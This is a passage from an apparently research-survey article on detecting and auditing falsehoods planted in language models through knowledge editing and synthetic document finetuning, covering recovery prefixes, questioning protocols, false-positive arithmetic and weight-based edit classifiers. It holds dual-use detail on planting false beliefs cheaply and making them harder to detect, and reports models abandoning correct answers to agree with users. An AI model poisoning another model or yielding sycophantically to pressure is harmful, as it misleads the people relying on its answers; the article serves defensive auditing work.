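| MEGA | 100 | 100 | 100 | 97 |

For the first three editors, the prompt naming the original answer did more damage than the doubt prompt without it in GPT-2 XL, but less in LLaMA2-7B. One possible reason for the LLaMA2-7B result is that the prompt naming the answer ends by restating the edited question almost word for word, which may trigger the edit again. The experiment can't test this explanation, but it shows that a doubt prompt without the answer isn't necessarily a gentler test, and that results from one model may not carry over to another.

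These survival rates don't distinguish a model that drops Richard Dawkins for Agatha Christie from one that goes back to Stephen King, but a rough calculation can connect them to the earlier reversion rates. With ROME on LLaMA2-7B, 41% of edits survived the prompt that named the original answer, so at most 59% can have reverted. If Ma and colleagues averaged the two prompts equally, that prompt contributes at most 29.5 points to their 40.7% reversion rate. The remaining 11 points imply that at least 22% of edits reverted after the objection alone. The same calculation gives about 22% for MEMIT but only 4% for IKE. This is only an estimate, because it assumes that the 120 edits resemble the 2,000 and that few replies contained both answers. It fits the results with Wikipedia passages, where ROME and MEMIT edits also reverted at substantial rates without any hint of the answer.

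SAKE and MEGA, the two methods that held up, leave the weights alone. When a detector judges that a question concerns an edited fact, they change the model's internal activity as it answers. *SAKE* (2025) reused Ma and colleagues' doubt prompts on the first 150 edits and compared its method with ROME and with an instruction that began "Imagine that" and stated the new fact. It found the in-context instruction particularly vulnerable to explicit doubt. This agrees with the IKE results in both tables, because the new fact is only text in the prompt and the user's objection comes after it.

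A prompt can name the original answer without expressing doubt, as the probes used by Xie and colleagues did. When a question stated the original zsRE fact to Qwen2.5-7B edited with AlphaEdit, the model gave the original answer in 23% of their test cases, but the original had become more probable than the edited answer in 58%. Neither figure is a general rate, because Xie and colleagues had kept only facts that at least one editor had failed to hold. The gap between the two figures suggests that many edits have lost most of their lead over the original answer even when the reply doesn't show it.

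### How readily models agree

Suppose a user tells a model that Stephen King wrote *Misery* and the model agrees. It may have recalled the fact, or it may agree with most confident users. A reversion rate measured this way mixes the two. If a model recalls the original answer in a share m of cases, and otherwise accepts whatever name the user supplies in a share a, the measured rate is

R = m + (1 − m)a, so that m = (R − a) / (1 − a).

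In an invented example, if a model reverts to the original answer 50% of the time but also accepts a plausible wrong name 30% of the time, only about 29% of cases are evidence of recall. Measuring the second rate takes one more set of prompts, in which the user insists on a third author such as Agatha Christie. Ma and colleagues did not run this control, so their combined rates can't separate memory from agreement. This estimate is also simplified, since a model may accept a true name more readily than a false one even when it couldn't have produced the true name unaided.

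Experiments on unedited models suggest that a can be very large. *Persuasion Dynamics in LLMs* (2025) put nine models through three turns of misleading persuasion on MMLU-Pro, a set of multiple-choice knowledge questions. Even GPT-4o, the most resistant model, kept its correct answer in only 27.32% of cases. The first turn had the greatest effect on accuracy and confidence, although weaker models such as Llama-3.1-8B kept changing their answers in later turns. An unedited model that abandons a correct answer under pressure looks much like an edited model that has reverted, at least to the person questioning it.

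The rate also varies widely between models. *Vulnerability of LLMs' Stated Beliefs?* (2026) measured how often models that started with the right answer kept it through repeated persuasive messages, after fine-tuning. Across the question sets and persuasion strategies, GPT-4o-mini kept its answer in 93% to 100% of cases and Llama 3.3-70B in 0% to 46%. One model's reversion rate is therefore a poor guide to another's unless we know how easily each changes its answer under persuasion.

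### Sustained argument

Models sometimes keep asserting a planted fact under persistent questioning. Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *Believe It or Not*, put 24 false facts into Llama 3.3 70B, one at a time, and then challenged the model in several ways. Each fact was a short narrative with supporting detail. The mildest described events after the model's training data ended, so nothing in that data contradicted them. The most extreme contradicted basic science, such as the claim that gravity follows an inverse cube law.

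They compared three ways of implanting a fact. The first was a system prompt, the instructions a model reads before the conversation, for which they picked the most convincing of 20 drafts. The second was AlphaEdit, for which they split the narrative into single-sentence claims. The third, synthetic document finetuning, trained the model on 40,000 generated documents, such as articles and textbook passages, that treated the fact as true, mixed with 40,000 ordinary web pages.

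In one test, Slocum and colleagues told the model that it had just been trained on something false and should answer from common sense and first principles. In another, Claude 4 Sonnet spent four turns pointing out contradictions and arguing that the fact was false. Another model judged whether each reply fitted the false fact or the true one, and they discarded ambiguous replies. Prompted models often gave up the false fact in the debate. AlphaEdit was weak throughout, so its failure under pressure is partly due to edits that had never fully worked. The models trained on documents mostly kept the false fact and often argued back with details from the invented narrative, but they were less reliable on the most extreme claims. The model with the altered law of gravity used it to solve physics problems, but could identify it as false when asked to criticise a text that stated it.

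Llama 3.3-70B is the same model that gave way easily in *Vulnerability of LLMs' Stated Beliefs?*, although there it had been fine-tuned differently and was asked other questions. If a tendency to agree explained everything, four turns of argument should have changed the document-trained models' answers too. How the fact got into the model seems to matter at least as much as the model's general willingness to yield. An auditor also can't conclude much from a model that keeps its answer, since thorough training on a falsehood may make it as firm as knowledge would.

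Longer reasoning made little difference. Slocum and colleagues implanted six false facts in Qwen3-32B, a model that reasons in text before it answers, and gave it up to 1,200 tokens (word pieces) of reasoning, with instructions to look for contradictions. None of four ways of lengthening the reasoning consistently weakened the false facts. In one case the model noted that 350°F is the usual advice for baking a cake and still chose the implanted 450°F. The study covers only one training method, which uses a great deal of text, so it doesn't show how a single ROME or MEMIT edit would hold up with longer reasoning.

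### Optimised input

The highest recovery rates come from inputs that a computer has optimised to bring the original answer back. MEMENTO, a method from Baser and colleagues, uses a recovery prefix made of either numbers or ordinary text, and neither changes the edited model's weights.

A model converts each word piece of its input into a list of numbers called an embedding. The continuous form of MEMENTO adds a prefix of 16 embeddings before the question. These don't have to match real words, so training can adjust them freely. Baser and colleagues edited 1,000 CounterFact facts, trained one prefix on all of them, and tested it on 1,000 other edited facts. They did this for GPT-2 XL, GPT-J and Llama3-8B with five editors: MEMIT, AlphaEdit, PRUNE, RECT and CoME. The last three are variants of MEMIT designed to limit damage to the rest of the model.

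Training minimises a sum of four penalties:

L = L_rec + λ₁L_pref + λ₂L_flu + λ₃L_dist

The first, L_rec, is −ℓ(o), where ℓ(o) is the average log-probability that the edited model gives to the tokens of the original answer after the prefix and the question. It falls as the original answer becomes more likely. L_pref is −log σ(β[ℓ(o) − ℓ(o′)] − γ), where ℓ(o′) is the same average for the edited answer and σ maps any number to the range 0 to 1. With β = 2 and γ = 0.5, it rewards making the original answer clearly more likely than the edited one. L_flu penalises the prefix for changing the model's predictions on unrelated sentences. L_dist pulls the edited model's next-word probabilities towards those of the model before editing.

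Training therefore needed the original answers to 1,000 edited facts, and the full version also needed predictions from the unedited model. Someone with only a suspect model would have neither. The unedited model matters less. In a test with MEMIT edits, dropping L_dist left recovery almost unchanged in GPT-2 XL and Llama3-8B and lowered it from 80% to 75.5% in GPT-J, though the prefix then did more harm to how the model handled ordinary text. The known answers are harder to drop, since both main penalties use them directly. Because the prefix worked on facts outside its training set, someone with the full weights might be able to make a thousand edits of their own and train on those. Whether this would expose an earlier edit by someone else is untested.

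The main score is how often the prefix restores the unedited model's top word, which Holmov and colleagues also measured for their weight mask. The continuous prefix averaged 80.07% over the 15 combinations of model and editor, compared with about 73% for the mask. The next table gives percentages averaged over the five editors. "Other editors" means that Baser and colleagues trained the prefix on one editor and tested it on another.

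| Model | Prefix, same editor | Prefix, other editors | Weight mask, same editor | Text prefix |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL | 78 | 76 | 79 | 52 |
| GPT-J | 79 | 78 | 73 | 48 |
| Llama3-8B | 83 | 81 | 67 | 46 |

The prefix lost only a point or two when it was used with another editor. Baser and colleagues take this as a sign that the recovery signal is not specific to one editing procedure. That is a fair reading for this family of methods, but the five editors are very similar. They all use MEMIT's calculation of keys and values, with the same settings, and change the same layers. They differ mainly in how they turn that calculation into a weight update, so the result is weak evidence about fine-tuning, MEND or SERAC.

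A match with the unedited model also does not always restore the true fact, because that model's top word was often something else. In a separate test of factual recall, only 14.6% of unedited GPT-2 XL's continuations and 29.1% of Llama3-8B's began with the reference answer. Many of the matches must therefore restore some other prediction, which may be a wrong answer or a common word that starts a longer phrase. The 80% measures how often the earlier top word returned, and the share of true facts recovered could be much smaller.

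### Recovery by text alone

The continuous prefix requires access to the model's embeddings, which a chat service doesn't offer. The second form of MEMENTO replaces it with 16 ordinary tokens. A search starts from a list of words and repeatedly tries swapping one token for another that gradients suggest is promising, keeping whichever version best favours the original answers on a batch of training facts. The search uses only the first two penalties, so it needs the original and edited answers but not the unedited model.

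The text prefixes recovered the original answer in 49.0% of cases on average, and in 43% to 56% for individual combinations of model and editor. Baser and colleagues present this as a way to audit models through a standard text interface. A finished prefix needs only that interface, and the same prefix is used for every question. However, finding a prefix requires gradients from the weights of an edited model, and took between 1.4 and 6.3 hours on one graphics processor with MEMIT edits. Baser and colleagues trained a separate prefix for each model, so an outsider would first have to obtain a suitable copy of the model.

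The 49% is not comparable with Ma and colleagues' doubt results, because one compares the next word with an earlier model's prediction and the other looks for the true answer in a generated reply. The text prefix does have an advantage as evidence. It can't supply answers to the test facts, because it was the same for all of them and the search had never seen them.

### What the prefix does to the model

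The prefix weakens the edit's contribution inside the model. Baser and colleagues tracked the original answer through the layers of MEMIT-edited models. Without the prefix, the answer lost support in the later layers. With the prefix, it regained support at about the depth where it becomes likely in the unedited model.

Baser and colleagues also compared the internal states of edited and unedited models at the end of the question. A cosine similarity of 1 means two states point in the same direction. Without the prefix, the similarity in the last layer was 0.80 for GPT-2 XL, 0.68 for GPT-J and 0.66 for Llama3-8B. When the edited and unedited models received the same prefix, it rose to about 0.99 for all three. The rise fits the suppression account, though they say their analyses don't establish a cause. A prefix strong enough to dominate the internal state would also make any two related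 models look alike.

The prefix also improved unedited models, which supports this caution. GPT-J's share of correct answers rose from 33.0% to between 51.5% and 62.1%, depending on which editor's prefix it received, and Llama3-8B's rose from 52.8% to between 62.9% and 77.3%. The weight mask mostly lowered recall. So the prefix has partly learned a general way to get a model to answer factual questions directly, and it could produce a similar gain in an edited model even if it hasn't undone the edit.

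This gain is hard to reconcile with the main result. The prefix trained on MEMIT edits raised the share of unedited Llama3-8B's continuations that began with the reference answer from 29.1% to 71.8%, so it must have changed how the model begins its answer in at least four cases out of ten. Yet in the MEMIT-edited model, the same prefix reproduced the unedited model's usual first word in 84% of cases. Both results can be true if the tests used different facts, or if edited and unedited models respond differently to the prefix, but the second explanation fits poorly with the similarity of 0.99. Until someone resolves this, the 80% is better read as strong evidence that optimised input can bring back much of a model's earlier behaviour than as a precise rate at which edited facts return.

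## Can questioning tell a planted falsehood from an ordinary fact?

Questioning often makes a language model change its answer about an edited fact, but it often does the same for facts that nobody has edited. A test based on questioning therefore has both a detection rate, the share of edited facts it flags, and a false-positive rate, the share of unedited facts it flags by mistake. When edits are rare, most of the flagged facts can be unedited even if the false-positive rate is low.

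Suppose an auditor questions a model about 10,000 facts, 20 of which someone has edited. When challenged, the model drops its answer for 40% of the edited facts and 10% of the unedited ones. These rates are hypothetical.

| | Model drops its answer | Model keeps its answer | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Edited facts | 8 | 12 | 20 |
| Unedited facts | 998 | 8,982 | 9,980 |

Only 8 of the 1,006 alarms are real, which is less than 1%. The same result in odds is

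odds after an alarm = odds before × (detection rate ÷ false-positive rate).

The odds that a given fact is an edited one start at 20 to 9,980, or about 1 to 499. An alarm multiplies them by 40/10 = 4, which raises them only to 4 to 499. To reach even odds, the auditor needs evidence that is 499 times as likely to come from an edited fact as from an unedited one. To be 90% sure, the auditor needs evidence that is about 4,500 times as likely. Five independent tests, each multiplying the odds by 4, would get past even odds. But five objections to the same answer are not independent, since a model that is unsure who wrote an obscure novel will waver every time.

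Reducing false alarms helps more than catching more edits. If the test caught all 20 edits and kept its 10% false-positive rate, 2% of the alarms would be real. If it still caught only 40% of the edits but had a 1% false-positive rate, about 7% of the alarms would be real. A shorter, better-chosen list helps even more. With 100 suspect facts, 10 of them edited, the original 40% detection rate and 10% false-positive rate would produce 4 real alarms and 9 false ones.

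The total number of dropped answers is little help in telling whether a model has been edited. An unedited model would drop about 1,000 of the 10,000, give or take 30 by chance, and the 20 edits add only 6.

### How often unedited models give way

A false-positive rate of 10% is optimistic for many models. Nikeghbal, Kargaran and colleagues (2026), in *Who Flips?*, tested seven unedited models on 2,052 questions from MMLU, a multiple-choice benchmark that covers 57 subjects. They had a model write an argument for a wrong option. They then asked the same model the question in a fresh session and, if it answered correctly, showed it the argument and asked again. No user insisted or expressed disapproval. The table shows how often each model abandoned its correct answer, averaged over arguments of one to ten sentences.

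| Unedited model | Correct answers abandoned |
|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 97.3% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 75.8% |
| Qwen3.5-4B | 64.3% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 39.3% |
| GPT-5.1 | 23.4% |
| Gemma-4-26B | 23.0% |
| Qwen3.5-35B | 17.5% |

These rates limit how strongly an abandoned answer can indicate an edit. Even if Llama-3.1-8B dropped every edited fact, it would drop them only 1.03 times as often as unedited ones, so an auditor would learn almost nothing from this challenge. For Qwen3.5-35B, the ratio could be at most 5.7. Many editing experiments use Llama models with 8 billion parameters, which are closely related to the least stable model in the table.

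The rates also varied by subject, from 20.9% to 80.8%, so an auditor can't assume that a false-positive rate measured on history questions applies to medicine. The length of the argument mattered much less. The average rate rose by 7.1 points when Nikeghbal and colleagues told each model that it had written the argument in an earlier session. The researchers had switched off the models' reasoning modes, so the figures may overstate how easily the same models accept an argument when they reason first.

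Gentler challenges also change small models' answers. *No Usable Linear "Capitulation Direction" in Two Small LLMs* (2026) tested four kinds of pushback, ranging from a bare "Are you sure?" to appeals to authority and emotion. A Qwen model switched from a right answer to a wrong one in 41.8% of cases, and a Llama model did so in 43.1%. When the first answer was wrong, the same pushback led to the right one in only 12.5% and 14.0% of cases, respectively, out of 136 for each model.

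The second pair of figures is more useful to an auditor looking for planted falsehoods. If an edit that planted a falsehood only suppressed the original answer, the model should move from the wrong answer to the right one. Models corrected ordinary errors this way about one time in seven or eight. For ROME edits to Llama-2-7B-chat, the published rates suggest that at least 22% reverted after an objection that didn't name the original answer. If the true rate is close to 22%, an edited fact is less than twice as likely as an ordinary error to be corrected. This comparison is rough because the models and questions differ, but it suggests that a single reversion is weak evidence of a planted falsehood when the objection didn't name the original answer.

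### A protocol for questioning

A sound protocol begins with a list of facts that somebody might want to falsify, such as a drug's side effects or a company's legal record. The auditor asks about each one plainly and checks the answers against a trusted source, such as a medical reference book or a court register. Only the wrong answers can be planted falsehoods, so the auditor can set the others aside. If the model in the first example got 20% of its unedited facts wrong, about 2,000 ordinary errors would remain alongside the 20 planted ones. The starting odds that an answer was planted would then be about 1 to 100 instead of 1 to 499.

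Someone who only wants to know whether to rely on the model can stop there, because a wrong answer does the same damage whatever caused it. Further questioning helps show whether somebody planted the wrong answer.

The auditor then needs control facts to measure the false-positive rate. If the suspect answer is that Richard Dawkins wrote *Misery*, good controls are similarly famous novels whose authors the model also gets wrong. Somebody may have edited a control too, but if edits are rare this will hardly affect the rate.

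Controls should also match the suspect facts in how certain the model is of them. Huang and Zhang (2026), in *Anatomy of LLM Sycophancy*, replayed about 760,000 short exchanges in which eleven commercial models answered a question, received one line of pushback and were asked to answer again. In one set of 240 questions, the model had to judge whether an action was wrong or acceptable. Huang and Zhang sampled each judgement 21 times, then had the user state the opposite opinion. The models changed their verdict about 40 percentage points more often on questions where at least four of the 21 samples had disagreed with the rest than on questions where all 21 had agreed.

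Even on questions where the samples were unanimous, the opposing opinion raised the rate of changed verdicts by 17.5 points in Anthropic's Sonnet 5. Moral judgements also differ from facts such as who wrote a novel, so the effects may not be the same size for facts. An auditor can still use the method on facts by sampling an answer 20 times and choosing controls that are about as stable as that answer.

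Each challenge also needs a control that repeats the question without pushback, because models sometimes change an answer when simply asked again. For their control, Huang and Zhang deleted only the line of pushback. On the longer arithmetic problems in their second set of questions, Anthropic's Haiku 4.5 changed up to about 26% of its answers without any pushback. Without this control, an auditor would attribute those changes to the challenge.

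The challenges should run from neutral to suggestive:

1. Ask the question again without comment.
2. Ask whether the model is sure.
3. Object to the answer without offering another.
4. Insist on a plausible wrong answer, such as Agatha Christie.
5. Insist on the answer from the trusted source, Stephen King.

Insisting on Christie shows how readily the model accepts any name a user supplies. Each step should use a new conversation so the model can't copy a name from an earlier step.

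Each step of the questioning needs its own controls. Huang and Zhang found almost no relation between how easily models gave in to an opposing opinion and how easily they gave in to a bare challenge, with an average rank correlation of −0.01. An opposing opinion raised GPT-5-mini's rate of changed verdicts by 38.1 points, and a mild challenge raised it by 4.7. For Haiku 4.5 the figures were 13.1 and 21.7. An auditor who measured false positives with one wording and questioned the suspect facts with another could be off by several times in estimating the false-positive rate.

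The final question should be open ("Who wrote *Misery*?") rather than yes-or-no. In the same experiments, pressure made some models more likely to answer "no", by up to 26.4 points, however the question was worded. If a model answers "no" when asked whether Dawkins wrote *Misery*, the answer may reflect this bias.

By repeating each step many times, the auditor can measure a reversion rate for each fact and compare it with the rates for its controls. Fourteen reversions in twenty tries are much stronger evidence of a planted falsehood if the controls average two than if they average ten. Repetition reduces the effect of chance in any single reply, but it can't correct for a fact on which the model's answers are consistently unstable.

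The auditor should also record what the model changes each answer to. *Certainty robustness* (Saadat and Nemzer, 2026) separates justified corrections from unjustified changes in a benchmark of 200 reasoning and mathematics questions. It challenges models with both "Are you sure?" and "You are wrong!" and asks for a numerical confidence. An audit needs a similar distinction, since a model that replaces Dawkins with a different name each time is probably guessing, while repeated, unprompted switches to King suggest a stored association. The recovery prefix of Baser and colleagues also needs controls, because it improved the answers of unedited models too.

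None of these steps measures the detection rate. To measure it, the auditor has to make their own edits to a copy of the model and run the same protocol on them. This requires access to the weights, and the result holds only for the editing method the auditor used, which may differ from the one used to plant the falsehood.

### Checks that apply no pressure

An auditor can avoid the problem of agreeable models by looking for contradictions instead of objecting to the answer. The auditor asks about things that would be different if the edited answer were true. The simplest check is to reverse the question and ask which novels King wrote, because a standard edit changes the fact in only one direction.

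*ThinkEval* (Baser, Divakaran and Gurusamy, 2025) extended this to longer chains of questions. The researchers asked a model to reason step by step about a fact, split its reasoning into triples and joined these into a graph. People then removed errors and added missing links. The graph shows routes from the subject to the original answer, such as from Harry Potter to his house, Gryffindor, and then to its school, Hogwarts. After an edit, the auditor asks the questions along a route one at a time.

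Their measure, indirect fact recovery, compares each route before and after the edit. If p₁ to pₙ are the probabilities that the unedited model gives the expected answer at each of n steps, and p′₁ to p′ₙ are the probabilities after editing, the route's score is

(p′₁ × … × p′ₙ) ÷ (p₁ × … × pₙ).

The overall score is an average that weights each route by 1/√n, so shorter routes count more. A score near 1 means a user can still reach the original answer about as easily as before.

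One test used AlphaEdit to change Harry Potter's school from Hogwarts to Ilvermorny in Llama3-8B. The edit had perfect efficacy, yet 80 of the 100 routes still led to Hogwarts at least some of the time. Two-step routes scored 0.81, three-step routes 0.74 and five-step routes 0.40. The published overall score is 0.78, but applying the published weights to the score for each length gives about 0.63, so the count of 80 routes is the safer figure. However, that count comes from one very famous fact, and few facts have a hundred routes leading to them.

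The full benchmark has 1,406 routes. The table gives recovery and preservation scores. Preservation measures how well the model still answers questions about neighbouring facts compared with its unedited version. For both scores, 1 means no change.

| Editor | Llama3-8B: recovery | Llama3-8B: preservation | Qwen2.5-7B: recovery | Qwen2.5-7B: preservation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaEdit | 0.51 | 0.89 | 0.50 | 0.87 |
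| MEMIT | 0.55 | 0.86 | 0.58 | 0.86 |
| RECT | 0.49 | 0.82 | 0.57 | 0.85 |
| PRUNE | 0.19 | 0.70 | 0.51 | 0.77 |
| ROME | 0.13 | 0.69 | 0.33 | 0.67 |

The original answer appears hardest to recover after a ROME edit, but ROME also did the most damage to neighbouring facts. Questions about Gryffindor can't lead back to Hogwarts if the model no longer knows what Gryffindor is. Baser and colleagues read the low scores as a possible sign of over-editing, and the preservation figures support that reading. An auditor may therefore find either neighbouring facts that still imply the old answer or neighbouring facts that the model no longer recalls reliably.

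Mao, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *EditRisk-Bench*, found a similar gap between an edit and its consequences when they planted harmful claims. After ROME edits, Llama3-8B gave the planted answer to 99.1% of direct questions but followed the claim on only 58.4% of related ones. The corresponding figures were 87.2% and 53.9% for Mistral-7B, and 99.4% and 56.0% for Qwen2.5-7B. Mao and colleagues conclude that such edits largely preserve general abilities and are hard to detect. Their locality scores, which measure whether unrelated answers survive an edit, fit poorly with this conclusion. The scores were between 41% and 50% after ROME edits, compared with about 95% for KN, an editor that hardly changed the models' answers. An auditor who could compare a ROME-edited model with the original would therefore find many changes in its unrelated answers.

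An auditor without the unedited model has to allow for ordinary inconsistency. *ThinkEval* scores routes relative to what the model could do before the edit, so it gives no false-positive rate for someone who has only the suspect model. As a rough calculation, if an unedited model gets each link right 90% of the time, it will get every link right on 73% of three-link routes and only 59% of five-link routes. Many ordinary facts would then appear to contradict related facts. Short routes are better for this reason, and the original answer also survived best on them in the Harry Potter test.

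Looking for contradictions has an advantage over repeated objections because different lines of questioning can provide partly separate evidence. If questions about Gryffindor, Harry's teachers and his journey to school all lead to Hogwarts, doubt about one fact or a tendency to please the user can't easily explain the agreement. The lines of questioning share some links, so they aren't fully independent, but combining them is a more promising way to overcome odds of 1 to 499 than asking "Are you sure?" again. Nobody has yet measured how well this works.

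### Falsehoods planted with documents

Checks for consequences work because simple edits change little beyond the fact itself. Someone planting a falsehood can avoid this weakness by choosing another method. Slocum and colleagues, whose document-trained models mostly kept their false facts when challenged with arguments, also tested whether the models applied those facts in related tasks. After planting the claim that cakes bake at 450°F, they asked the model to write code for a smart oven, answer questions about safety rules in commercial bakeries, and estimate a bakery's maintenance budget.

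AlphaEdit mostly failed these tests, and writing more edits per claim didn't reliably help. Facts planted through a system prompt did appear in the model's work, and so did facts planted with documents, except for the most extreme claims. One model trained to accept a false law of gravity applied it when estimating how likely astronomers are to find exoplanets. An auditor looking for contradictions would find fewer in a document-trained model, because the falsehood also changes its answers to related questions.

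Much of the difference came from how varied the documents were. Slocum and colleagues kept the number of documents at 40,000 and varied how many different prompts they used to generate them. Models trained on paraphrases of one text did about as well on direct questions as models trained on varied documents, but much worse on questions about consequences.

Planting falsehoods this way is inexpensive. Slocum and colleagues estimated that generating the documents cost about $80 per false fact with one commercial model and $16 with a cheaper one, not including training. Models usually began to adopt the false facts when trained on between 2,000 and 10,000 documents. Across models from 1 to 72 billion parameters, the method worked as well or better on the larger ones.

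Falsehoods were easier to plant if the model already leaned towards them. The probability that the unedited model gave to the false answer in a multiple-choice question predicted much of the variation in success (r² was near 0.6 on most measures). This is bad for the auditor, because control facts that match these falsehoods in certainty are also ones on which the model's confidence was never high.

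Document training can leave a different trace, though. The model may bring up the planted subject when nobody has asked about it. Slocum and colleagues trained one model on a false account of how regulators approved Relyvrio, a drug for the nerve disease ALS. In one example, it mentioned the drug when asked about choosing a career in healthcare policy. Models could sometimes name the planted subject when told they had recently been trained on false information. A single question often failed, but a second model that didn't know the planted fact could help find it over four turns of conversation.

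Asking whether the model held any surprising or unconventional beliefs often worked too. Slocum and colleagues attribute this to the generated documents, which used words of surprise far more often than ordinary web text. Someone planting a falsehood carefully could remove those words. Mixing ordinary web pages into the training data and starting each document with a marker that the model was not trained to predict also made the models much less likely to bring up the subject unprompted, although they still mentioned it somewhat more than models not trained on the documents.

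These questions can identify the subject of a model's recent training, whether or not the information it learned was true. Models named the planted subject about as often when told that the new information was true as when told that it was false. An honest supplier who had trained a model on recent medical news might see the same behaviour. The questions are therefore best used to choose which facts to check. If they point to one drug, each of a hundred facts about that drug is far more likely to be a planted falsehood than each of 10,000 facts about everything, and the auditor can check all hundred against a medical reference.

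### Who made the edit, and whether there is one

A false answer that reliably gives way to the true one is good evidence that the model holds two conflicting answers. Somebody may have planted the falsehood, a developer may have introduced it while making a correction from a faulty database, or the training text may have contained both answers because the fact had changed or was the subject of a common myth. The replies don't reveal who was responsible or whether the cause was malice or a mistake. That evidence has to come from outside the conversation, such as from records of who trained the model and who uploaded the file.

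Corrective edits also revert under questioning, as Ma and colleagues found when they gave GPT-J real updates. An auditor who saw only the reversions could therefore mistake a developer's honest update for tampering. Checking the answers against a trusted source prevents this, if the source is more recent than the update.

A model that passes every test may still contain a planted falsehood. In the example with 10,000 facts, 12 of the 20 edited facts held firm. A fact that holds firm has about a 1 in 750 chance of being edited, compared with 1 in 500 before the test, so the auditor has learned very little. Against a falsehood planted with documents, the detection rate may be no better than the false-positive rate, in which case a pass is no evidence that the fact is unedited. The results also don't cover facts missing from the list. An auditor who has the weights can look for traces of an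 edit without first guessing its subject, which no list of questions allows.

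## What can internal states and weights show that questioning cannot?

An auditor with access to a model's full weights can examine it without arguing with it, so the model's tendency to agree with users can't distort the result. Researchers have built four kinds of tools that use this access.

| Tool | What it needs | What it returns |
|---|---|---|
| Edit classifier | A list of suspect facts, and examples of edited and unedited facts | "Edited" or "unedited" for each fact |
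| Edit-type classifier | The same, with each example labelled by type | A type of edit, or "unedited" |
| EditScope | The edited matrix, and several hundred example edits | The edited answer |
| Singular-value reversal | The edited matrix | A model that mostly gives its earlier answers |

Like questioning, the two classifiers need a list of facts. EditScope and reversal start from a matrix, so they can expose or undo an edit the auditor never thought to ask about.

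### With a trusted copy

All four tools are for an auditor who has no trusted copy of the model from before the suspected edit. Li, Song and colleagues (2024) point out in *Identifying Knowledge Editing Types in Large Language Models* that detection is trivial with such a copy, because comparing the two sets of weights shows whether anything has changed. For a ROME edit, subtracting the original weights from the edited ones leaves W′ − W = abᵀ in a single layer and zeros everywhere else, and copying W back undoes the edit exactly.

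Further training makes this harder. If a supplier plants a few falsehoods and also trains the model on news articles, every matrix may change, and the difference no longer isolates the edits. The auditor can still use the copy for questioning, by asking both models the same questions and looking only at the facts on which they disagree. This removes the ordinary errors that the two models share.

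### Classifying facts as edited or unedited

*Has this Fact been Edited?* (2024) introduced the first of the four tools. The researchers edited GPT2-XL and GPT-J with ROME, MEMIT, MEND and MALMEN, which trains a second network as MEND does but combines many edits into one update. They made 1,000 edits in each setting, using facts from zsRE or CounterFact, and kept those that also held under a paraphrase. For each fact, they recorded the model's last internal state and its 1,000 highest next-word probabilities at the end of the question. They then trained AdaBoost, a classifier that combines many simple decision rules, on 63 edited and 63 unedited facts.

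The table gives F1 scores in per cent. F1 is the harmonic mean of precision (the share of flagged facts that are edited) and the detection rate. A classifier trained on the unedited models scored between 46 and 50, about what guessing would give.

| Editor | GPT2-XL, zsRE | GPT2-XL, CounterFact | GPT-J, zsRE | GPT-J, CounterFact |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ROME | 96.6 | 92.7 | 98.0 | 90.7 |
| MEMIT | 74.2 | 74.5 | 88.7 | 77.9 |
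| MEND | 72.5 | 53.6 | 81.4 | 59.4 |
| MALMEN | 70.4 | 67.7 | 76.0 | 62.0 |

ROME edits stand out because they make the model unusually sure of the edited answer. MEND raises the model's confidence in unedited facts as well, and MALMEN raises it only slightly, so their edits are harder to detect. On CounterFact, a classifier that used probabilities alone did better on MEND edits to GPT-J, with an F1 of 76.5. But it reached that score by flagging 96% of the edited facts and, judging from its precision, about 55% of the unedited ones.

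If half the facts in the test sets were edited, as the scores on unedited models suggest, precision also roughly shows how strongly a flag indicates an edit. In GPT-J, a flag was about 70 times as likely for a ROME-edited zsRE fact as for an unedited one. For MEMIT-edited CounterFact facts, the ratio was about 4. If only one fact in 500 is edited, even a ratio of 70 produces about seven false alarms for every correct flag.

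The classifier could also raise more false alarms on well-known facts. GPT-J gave low probabilities to its answers on these benchmarks before editing, so the classifier may have learned to recognise confidence in general. A model is also confident about facts that appeared thousands of times in its training data. Testing the classifier on such facts would show whether it can distinguish them from edits.

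An auditor who doesn't know of any edits in the suspect model can still train the classifier on edits to the original version of that model. When trained on edits to the original GPT2-XL and GPT-J, the classifier did about as well on versions that others had since trained to follow instructions. For ROME edits to GPT2-XL, F1 was 95% on the instruction-trained version and 96.6% on the original. Performance fell further when the benchmark changed too. F1 was still between 83% and 91% for ROME and between 70% and 77% for MEMIT, but it fell as low as 6.8% for MALMEN.

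The researchers assumed throughout that they knew the editing method. They left out edits made by fine-tuning. They also left out SERAC and similar editors because an auditor can undo those edits by removing the added modules.

### Sorting edits into benign and malicious

A classifier that only detects edits doesn't distinguish a planted falsehood from a developer's correction. Li and colleagues tried to distinguish them with a task called Knowledge Editing Type Identification (KETI). Their benchmark has 1,157 edited items and 275 unedited ones. The edited items include factual updates and four malicious types: misinformation, offensive content, bias, and answers that encourage harmful behaviour. They edited four models of up to 13 billion parameters with three editing methods. One fine-tunes a single layer, one stores edits in a lookup table between layers, and one rewrites whole layers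 to hold longer texts.

Li and colleagues trained eight classifiers. Five used the model's last internal state, and three used only the reply and the probabilities of its words, which a commercial service might return. At the time, the OpenAI and DeepSeek interfaces gave the 20 highest probabilities for each word, Grok's gave eight and Claude's gave none. The average F1 across 92 tests was 0.745, and the reported error rate in the best case was 13.82%. Unedited items were the hardest to recognise, and the classifiers tended to misclassify them as edited. Less than a fifth of the benchmark's items are unedited, but nearly all facts in a real model are, so the overall error rate would probably be higher in a real model.

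It is also doubtful that the classifiers recognise types of edits. One of them saw only the question and the reply, with no probabilities or internal states, and averaged an F1 of about 0.78. The best of the three that worked from a service's output averaged about 0.80, so most of the information came from the text. The benign updates came from zsRE, while the malicious items came mainly from collections of harmful statements, so a question about tax fraud or a racial insult revealed the type of edit.

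This helps little with a falsehood such as the claim that Richard Dawkins wrote *Misery*, which looks like any other update to a fact. The auditor still has to check the claim against a trusted source.

Li and colleagues tested the classifiers on editors not seen in training. In 111 of 144 comparisons, the classifiers kept more than 60% of their usual score. This suggests some of what they learn carries over, but a classifier with a usual F1 of 0.8 could fall to just above 0.48 and still meet that threshold.

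### Reading the edited answer from the matrix

EditScope, from *Tracing and Reversing Edits in LLMs*, needs no list of facts. It gives the model the same five meaningless tokens every time and varies the edited matrix. Training adjusts the other weights in one layer until the model outputs the edited answer for each matrix.

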